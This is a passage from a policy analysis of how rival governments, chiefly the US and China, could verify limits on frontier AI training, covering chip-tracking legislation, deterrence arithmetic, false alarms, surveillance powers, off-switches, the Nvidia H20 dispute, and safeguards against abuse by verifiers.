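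The chip industry has given conflicting answers in public and in private about whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

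In early December 2026 the act was not yet law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Rehman expected the final text before the end of December.

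If it passes, the act could give governments practical experience tracking chips after they are sold, which a registry would also require. It would apply only to chips sent to other countries or moved within them, so it would not help a foreign government check American developers.

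## Would rival governments accept the checks and act on them?

Verification between rivals depends on whether each government will let the other check its data centers and whether it will respond if the other cheats. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to let each other inspect their training runs.

### What each side risks

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. If one of ten suspicious tremors in a year had been a bomb, three random inspections would have had a 30 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 70 percent chance. But every inspection was also an opportunity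 to spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left underground tests legal.

Daley applies this history to AI, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side also shows it weaknesses in the other that it could exploit in a later war.

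Under an AI agreement, each country would be both a prover, showing that it complies, and a verifier, checking that its rival does. Proving compliance could lead a country to lose the weights of its best models, reveal what its armed forces do with AI, and show a rival which buildings to attack in a war. If its own checks missed a violation, it could also end up obeying the limit while the rival secretly trained a stronger model.

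The United States has more to lose from theft because it is ahead. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, Rhodium Group expects the country to have 7 to 12 times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, depending on how strictly Washington enforces the controls. Daley thinks a country would also have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected a large lead in AI to become permanent. China would have to show how many advanced chips it has, including any smuggled ones.

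Better analysis could make both governments more reluctant to accept the checks, because AI helps a verifier detect violations and also infer things it was not supposed to learn. In the demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, an AI model estimated another model's size from readings such as power use and temperature. A government that hands over a year of meter data cannot know what a rival will be able to learn from it in 2030.

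### Arrangements that protect secrets

The conflict eases most when the verifier learns the result of a check without seeing the underlying data. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to stop confidential data from leaving the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) proposes a neutral data center that both sides oversee, where software compares the developer's records with its earlier commitments. Both sides can read the software in advance and confirm that it keeps none of the data, which they can't do with human inspectors, who remember what they see.

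A neutral data center could also protect the verifier's secrets. A test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

Confidential computing, the commercial technology based on trusted execution environments, is less suitable for rival governments. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used it to run jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organization. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China, and he would not rely on it to protect state secrets.

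Some checks still need people on site. Under the "managed access" rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. Similar rules would work well for counting chips or examining seals, which don't require looking at a screen, but they would not help inspectors find out what the chips are computing.

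Military computing is the hardest case, because a defense ministry is unlikely to let a rival's equipment repeat its work, even in a sealed room. The parties could exempt a fixed number of military chips and let inspectors count them. Suppose each country could keep 5,000 unmonitored H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months on those chips, but one of 10^24 would take only six days. The exemption would therefore be tolerable if the agreement set a high cap on the size of training runs, but it would make a low cap pointless.

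Locations are easier to protect. Krawec notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps governments' declarations confidential, and thinks developers might be more willing to list their hardware under the same rule. Secrecy matters little for the largest sites, which are already visible in satellite images. For smaller ones, a government could hash each address together with a secret random number and hand over only the hashes. If the other side suspected a building, the government would have to reveal the matching entry or admit it had not declared the site.

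### A joint paper from Chinese and Western researchers

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers from China and Western countries. It draws on past cooperation to examine what the US and China could verify together and where the limits lie. The paper first turns broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, then discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

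Judging by the category names, inspectors, auditors and interviews would count as oversight, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and network taps, meters and on-chip mechanisms as infrastructure. Each category has a different political drawback. Oversight is available soonest but reveals the most to foreigners. Proofs reveal the least, but purely cryptographic ones take far too much computing for a large training run. Infrastructure could work continuously, but only if both sides trust the devices, and neither trusts chips that the other made.

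Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Chinese and Western researchers can evidently agree on an agenda, but neither government has adopted it.

### When would a government choose not to cheat?

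Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, doesn't expect perfect verification. As Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, an agreement needs to make cheating easy enough to detect, and costly enough, that each side prefers to comply. Cankaya's overview takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

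chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a government, inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting it, and the penalty is $30 billion. The expected penalty is $15 billion, which is more than the run is worth, so the government is better off complying. The table shows what happens if detection does not always lead to punishment.

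| After a violation | Expected cost of cheating | More than the $10 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Every detection brings the penalty | 0.5 × $30 billion = $15 billion | Yes |
| The cheater passes off 40% of detections as malfunctions | 0.5 × 0.6 × $30 billion = $9 billion | No |
| Other governments also punish only half of the remaining cases | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $30 billion = $4.5 billion | No |
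| The same, but inspectors detect every violation | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $30 billion = $9 billion | No |

In the last row, even perfect detection fails to deter the government, because it can still explain away a violation or its partners can choose to ignore it.

The condition assumes that the cheater keeps the gain when caught. If inspectors always stop a run that they detect, the cheater profits only when it escapes detection, and at a 50 percent chance of detection any penalty above $10 billion is enough, instead of $20 billion. Detecting runs in time to stop them can therefore replace part of the penalty, and it has to replace nearly all of it when the stakes are very high. If the secret run could bring a permanent lead worth $1 trillion, the penalty for a cheater who kept that lead would have to exceed $2 trillion, and it is hard to imagine a penalty that large.

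### False alarms and disputed evidence

A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the verifier's software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya's overview argues that if governments excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, cheaters can use the same excuse, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. It cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalation based on ambiguous technical evidence.

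False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because they punish governments that comply. In the example, suppose the system accuses an honest government 20 percent of the time and every accusation brings the penalty. The average penalty is then $6 billion for an honest government and $15 billion for one that cheats. Cheating adds only $9 billion in penalties, which is less than the government gains from it, so the government does better by cheating.

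Most alarms would also be false. If a government cheats in one year out of 20, and the system raises an alarm in half of the years when it cheats and a tenth of the years when it doesn't, only about one alarm in five is genuine. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the share would rise to 57 percent, and a third would raise it to 87 percent. This supports Cankaya's proposal that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing investigations, which must end by attributing the problem to either error or malice. They would also have to test the equipment first to learn which false alarms are common.

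The last stage might be a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and its executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever used this right. A demand amounts to a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing and invites a demand in return. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by giving each side a yearly quota of visits, and it could let each side choose sites without stating a reason. The quotas discussed in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks applied only to the sites of suspicious tremors.

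### Violations that nobody punishes

Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. That would shorten arguments, but a government could still decide that responding isn't worth it. Koopmanschap and Barten list penalties and dispute settlement as a separate part of an agreement and analyze only the technical part, so a scheme that passes their test could still fail because its penalties or dispute settlement don't work.

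Enforcement can stall even within one country, as it has with American export controls. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing Nvidia processors, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. The department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, after the story came out. Rhodium Group also expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from fully enforcing its controls.

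Between the two powers, the most credible punishment may be for the side that was cheated to stop complying too. That threat would deter a government that values the agreement, but carrying it out would end the restraint the agreement exists to provide. Smaller responses, such as cutting power to the site involved until inspectors are satisfied, would be easier to impose but would work only while the cheater still cooperated.

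### Where the politics stands

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and notes the absence of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

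The idea became harder to promote abroad in September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China.

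Many Americans who want to slow AI development regard chip controls as necessary. By Rhodium Group's summary, they reason that if AI that builds its own successors is as powerful and dangerous as they believe, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Chip controls would slow China without its consent. Verification is a way to slow it by agreement, but Beijing has reason to doubt that offer when it comes from people who also propose chip controls.

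When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House's summary did not define an incident. Xi said that AI must remain under human control. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

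Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checks on training runs could not confirm that humans were in charge, because they don't show who approved a strike. Days before the meeting, Washington had issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power in other countries.

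### Would either country admit inspectors?

Skeptics have good reasons to doubt that rival governments would accept the checks and act on them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that mutually binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves safety separately. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that talks with China must not drift toward "global governance", and it would be hard to argue that a joint inspectorate is not a form of it.

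Lee finds little more support for restraint in China. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with threats to political stability, and he proposed stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, not slower development. Public military doctrine shows little sign of support for restraint either. Some Chinese researchers and officials worry about losing control of AI, but Lee thinks they have much less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

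A government that admitted inspectors could also suspend inspections later, just when its rival was most worried. China suspended talks with the US on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Equipment that sends hashes continuously would at least reveal a suspension within minutes, though it could not show what happened afterwards.

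Supporters of verification reply that governments cannot seriously negotiate limits until they know what they could check. Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can verify it. Amodo wants engineers to build the tools first, so that governments can choose to use them later. It proposes checking a few narrow claims, such as that a site is running only inference, while keeping weights and data private. Rivals could do some of this work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification research one of the most suitable areas for cooperation.

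Amodo takes the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as its example. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because it doubted it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. An AI version could be much smaller, with American and Chinese engineers attacking the same network tap on a rack of chips that held no secrets.

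This precedent supports a limited version of the reply. The experiment took place while relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly, and both governments already wanted the treaty to work. Daley argues that verification cannot create an interest in restraint in AI either. Research on the tools is still worthwhile, because it takes years and one serious accident could change a government's view of restraint.

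Rivals might first accept an AI agreement like the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could largely detect them without entering the other's territory. The AI agreement would cover only training runs so large that satellites and chip records would probably reveal them. Daley considers a still weaker bargain, in which each country would announce its largest runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limit on their size. This monitoring would need some of the same access as a cap on training runs, so the bargain would show whether either government will open its data centers at all.

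## What surveillance and control would verifiers gain?

Verifiers would need some power, though much less than the owner of a single AI project. Somebody has to keep the list of chips, enter data centers and, if an agreement restricts research, find out what researchers are doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes whether people obeyed a rule, from enforcement, which makes them obey it. Of the five powers in the table, seeing, entering and watching people mainly serve verification, while approving and stopping serve enforcement. An agreement could give all five to one organization or divide them among several.

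| Power | Checks that need it | What it reveals or controls | Likely holder | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Chip registry, cloud records, network taps, on-chip reports | Who owns chips, where they are, what they run | Registry office, cloud companies, technical inspectors | Stealing trade secrets, spying on lawful users |
| Entering | Chip counts, seal checks, challenge inspections, searches | Whatever is in the building, including files | Inspectors, police with a warrant | Espionage, harassing a company |
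| Watching people | Checks on banned research | Researchers' work, contacts and plans | Inspectors, intelligence agencies | Political repression |
| Approving | Compute caps that allow some runs by permission | Plans, before the work starts | National regulator or treaty council | Favoring one developer, blocking harmless research |
| Stopping | Operating licenses, off-switches | Whether chips work at all | Whoever holds the signing keys | Coercing companies or countries |

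### Seeing what chips do

Most checks on a compute cap depend on knowing who has AI chips, where the chips are and how heavily they are used. That information is sensitive even if no model weights leave the site. An enemy could use it to choose targets, and a competitor could use it to work out when a developer began a large run.

Cloud companies would gain some of the surveillance and control. Under the customer checks that Ansari describes, they would ask anyone renting a large amount of computing power who owns the business, who runs it and what the computing is for. A US executive order imposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in October 2023, and the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

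Reports from the chips themselves could reveal more. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn that a government could use hardware meant for monitoring the largest developers to spy on individuals who use the same chips lawfully. They add that some designs would allow "far-reaching control and monitoring" of AI chips, but they think careful design can limit a regulator's power. For example, a chip might produce a signed report only when its owner wants to prove something, and have no connection that lets a regulator monitor or control it remotely. A treaty could still require owners of large clusters to deliver these reports. The verifier would then learn what it needed about a large run without being able to inspect chips at will.

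The most intrusive form of surveillance would be reading what people ask AI models to do. A compute cap does not require this, but a ban on AI research might, because an AI system that designs new algorithms mostly does inference. Scher therefore lists classifiers that would scan prompts, answers and tool use for signs of banned research. He suggests automating the scan so that people see only suspicious cases. Inspectors could still have to read many innocent requests. In Cankaya's example, a site with 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. If a classifier wrongly flagged one request in a million, inspectors would receive 17,000 innocent requests a day from that site, or 17 million if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand.

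### Searching buildings and watching researchers

Inspectors who count chips or examine seals need to enter only the halls where the chips are. Looking for banned research is more invasive, because the evidence is in notebooks, messages and code, and a search for one forbidden experiment also exposes everything else in them. Scher proposes international warrants to search properties, files and computers, since researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each warrant. That would make it harder for a government to be lenient with its own people, and for foreign inspectors to search too freely.

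His catalog of 28 measures includes several that would monitor researchers at work. Those whose normal work is close to banned research might have to run monitoring software on their work devices, overseen by inspectors. Many companies and government agencies already use such software on their own staff, but the outside inspectors would be new. If governments feared that researchers would evade the software, governments could make them work in secure rooms without personal phones and could log when they came and went. Intelligence agencies could also intercept communications, search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and question people close to a researcher.

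Scher's list of eight measures against secret projects, sorted by a rough weighing of costs and benefits, ends with polygraphs and sting operations. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further. If governments tested everybody, though, most of the people they investigated would be innocent, as with any screening for a rare offense. In an invented example, if 20 of 20,000 researchers worked on a secret project, and the test flagged 80 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else, it would flag 16 guilty researchers and about 2,000 innocent ones.

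In a sting, officers might pose as recruiters for a forbidden project to see who accepts, or as customers who want to rent chips for one. Police already use stings against drug dealers and terrorists. Stings would probably make researchers wary of any stranger who approached them, including an inspector offering a genuine way to report violations in confidence.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee inspectors' interviews with the researcher to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. This would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but a researcher who wanted to expose a secret government project could hardly do so with an official of that government in the room.

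Scher says that some of the 28 measures may prove undesirable. He warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use them for political repression, excessive surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. Whistleblower programs carry little of this risk. The risk from the other measures depends largely on whom governments choose to watch. Scher cites estimates of the number of relevant researchers ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer.

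### Permission and off-switches

A permission rule makes developers reveal their plans before a run. The threshold determines how many developers it affects. The plans by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set it at 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. At the 2025 price used earlier, those chips would cost about $90 million. MIRI's draft sets the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. Three H100s, costing less than $100,000, could reach that in 100 days, so many university groups would have to apply for permission.

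Inspectors would also check that the runs approved under that draft used only accepted methods, such as those on a whitelist, as Scher and colleagues propose. The later catalog adds reviews of research plans before work begins and of results before publication. Scher cites an American precedent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security. Reviews would prevent some accidental violations, but they would also let a few officials see everyone's best ideas first, and a corrupt reviewer could suppress an idea or pass it to a favored company.

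A verifier can detect a violation without an off-switch, report it, and leave the host government to cut the site's power. Off-switches become useful when nobody expects the host to cooperate, which is also when the host has most reason to fear them. Al Ramiah and colleagues envisage hardware that would let authorities shut down large clusters remotely, or would shut them down automatically above a threshold. In another variant, region locking, a chip stops working if it cannot confirm its location. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling because whoever controlled it could use it as leverage against them.

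Owners of chips that need regular licenses depend on the office that issues the licenses. Anyone who stole the office's signing key could license forbidden work. If an attack or a political dispute closed the office, honest owners' chips would stop working as their licenses expired.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In the summer of 2025, suspicion that American chips contained remote controls led to a dispute between Nvidia and the Chinese government. Reuters reported that year that Bill Foster, the congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, had been planning a bill that would direct regulators to require tracking of exported chips and to prevent chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential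 Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) also proposed licenses that expire and international cooperation on licensing AI chips.

In mid-July 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export restrictions, in China. On July 31, China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. The summons relied on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to a translation of the statement in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of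 Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues against building such features into any chip. Nvidia calls these features a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the existence of a government backdoor also undermined users' confidence.

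Nvidia has a good case against secret switches in its chips, because anyone who discovers one could use it. The case is weaker against a published mechanism that the buyer has accepted, although a switch that someone else controls still gives attackers one more target. Nvidia also points out that its processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but an agreement could limit licensing to AI chips in data centers.

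By August 12, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) attributes this to unnamed people who knew of the notices. Neither the summons nor the notices prove that the chip had a hidden switch. China's government also wants companies to use domestic chips, and Nvidia had sales to protect.

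Nvidia has since built its own tracking software, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor their chips in different data centers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* explains that the location function is optional and uses the chips' confidential-computing features to indicate which country they are in. This fits the distinction Nvidia drew in its August statement, where it accepted software features under the customer's control.

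The American chip industry opposes making such functions compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing to require unproven features could damage global trust in American chips. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that argues for location checks, replies that a check based on signal delay would be neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because the owner would run the software openly and it would work separately from the chip's computing. The check could locate a chip to within about 80 kilometers. Running the software openly answers the objection about secrecy, but an owner legally required to run it has little control over it, and Chinese officials might object to the tracking even if they could read all the code.

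Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America, it would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, and a system would verify the license before a chip could connect. If the requirement covered exported chips, it would come close to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator complained about. Congress may reduce the number of new chips in China that the requirement could cover. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Congress was close to amending the annual defense bill to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

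### How limited powers could grow

A verifier could start with narrow powers and gain wider ones without anyone planning it. One reason is that governments have to lower a cap as training methods improve, and each reduction brings in smaller organizations. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, which helps regulators keep up with AI but leaves less time for anyone to object. They note that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU AI Act without full approval from Parliament.

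A scan of users' requests would be even easier to extend. AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, and Scher expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list. A government could add political organizing in much the same way. Scher thinks it is much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the scan covers every request. Such proof would make the ban on research more credible, but it would also assure a censor that no conversation went unscanned.

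Verifiers' powers can also shrink or go unused. The American order on cloud customers lasted 15 months, and no state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Timid inspectors might harm an AI agreement more than overly powerful ones would, particularly at first.

### A verifier compared with the owner of a single project

The owner of a single project would have the best models, the profits from them and most of the people who understand them, while a verifier would have records, access to buildings and perhaps the power to refuse licenses. Some abuses by a verifier would also be easier to notice. An owner could secretly change a model's instructions, whereas companies would know at once if a verifier disabled their chips. But if an inspector passed on a trade secret, it might go unnoticed.

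If a government can halt everyone else's training while its own AI systems go unchecked, its power as a verifier becomes more like that of an owner of centralized AI development. The US government already tries to control some training abroad. Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that the November 2026 US rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries are meant to hinder the training of advanced models. These rules are export controls and would not cap training by American developers.

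A government could enforce such rules directly if every chip it exported had an off-switch. Suppose it stopped all AI chips abroad for six months while its own developers kept working. If the computation needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, those developers would need about a third as much by the end of the six months. They would also have done six months of training that nobody else could do. The country would have close to a monopoly, even if it still had several competing laboratories.

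The danger therefore depends on who does the checking. A national regulator is good at getting evidence because it can use its country's police and courts. In a democracy, companies can sue it and voters can replace the government behind it, but it might still favor one developer or pressure critics. Where courts are not independent, its powers add to those the government already has over its people. In either case, a rival country has little reason to trust its findings.

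Rivals that inspect each other have a reason to keep inspections narrow, since each must accept whatever it demands of the other. That protects governments' secrets better than it protects researchers' privacy. The US and Chinese governments might both welcome an excuse to monitor AI researchers, who cannot retaliate. Intelligence agencies would also still do much of the monitoring, because the draft by Scher and colleagues supports independent checks by each country as well as joint ones. Arms control treaties since SALT I have similarly let each side use its own means of surveillance and barred the other from interfering.

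Other countries would have less protection. The executive council in Scher and colleagues' draft would start with only the United States and China, partly because a small group can change the agreement faster. Members would try to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out. They could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions and visa bans, then take stronger measures to disrupt it. Rules that a country had never voted on could therefore stop it from training large models.

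An international body would have no AI companies of its own to favor and could draw inspectors from many countries, but those inspectors might still pass secrets to their home governments. People they mistreated might also struggle to find a court that would hear the case. Nuclear and chemical inspectors rely on governments to act on what they find. If governments gave an AI inspectorate the keys to off-switches, it could enforce its own decisions against a country, so its voting rules would matter far more than those of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates.

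### What safeguards can guarantee

If the equipment works as designed, a technical limit constrains a verifier even when its leaders change their minds, whereas a promise holds only as long as the people in charge keep it. Most of the proposed safeguards combine technical limits with promises.

| Safeguard | Technical limit | Promise that someone could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints instead of data | The verifier cannot read a record from its hash | No government will demand the stored originals for other purposes |
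| Narrow questions agreed in advance | The sealed facility releases only the agreed answer | The parties will not add more intrusive questions |
| Approval by several governments | No single government can produce all the signatures | The governments will sign or refuse fairly |
| Open designs | Experts can look for hidden functions | The key holder will use the known functions properly |
| Mutual inspection | None, beyond the equipment that each side installs | Each side will keep admitting the other |
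| Expiry dates | A license runs out | Governments will end the powers and release the chips |

Fingerprints protect a developer's records from the verifier, but the developer has to keep the originals in case of a challenge. With a network tap at the edge of a data center, the originals may include every customer's requests. The host country's police could then demand an archive that the company might otherwise have deleted. An agreement could set a short storage period, though that would leave less time to investigate suspicions.

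A sealed facility can restrict each answer to yes or no, but a verifier can combine answers to learn more than any single one reveals. If a verifier may ask whether a training run exceeded any figure it chooses, ten questions are enough to narrow a total between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to one of 1,024 parts of that range. The parties therefore need to fix the questions in advance or limit their number. If the facility accepts new software only with both sides' signatures, neither side can add questions alone.

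Requiring several governments to approve could keep any one of them from controlling the off-switches. Ansari describes a proposal for licenses that need signatures from all or most of a chosen group. But with only two rivals, every arrangement has a serious flaw. If both must sign a license, each can shut down the other's chips. If both must agree before any chips stop, a cheater can keep its own chips running by refusing.

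One compromise is to form a larger group and require only some members to sign. If each license needed signatures from three of five governments, no government could stop another's chips by itself, and a cheater would need two others to sign. But any three could still shut out the remaining two. No one has built a prototype that requires joint cryptographic approval before a training run. Ansari lists unsettled questions, including who would choose the signers and what would happen if one of them failed to respond. Governments could also encrypt a model so that nobody could use it alone, but Reuel and colleagues report that leading methods for this make computation about 100 times slower.

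Open designs would address some of the suspicions in the H20 dispute. For example, the guarantee processor could use open-source security designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which outsiders can inspect for an undisclosed remote shutdown mechanism. Publishing the design would not satisfy a country that objects to having such a mechanism even when it is disclosed.

Expiry dates are the hardest safeguard to build into a chip, because a chip with an off-switch will still need licenses after the law behind them lapses. In Petrie's design with thousands of small locks, the key that checks licenses is part of the chip's wiring, so a new authority could not take over without the old authority's signing key. If the agreement ended and the licensing office closed, the chips would stop working. The office could prevent this by granting very large allowances before it closed, but the owners would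 have to trust it to do so. Chips that only sign reports don't have this problem, because their owners can keep using them after they stop handing over the reports.
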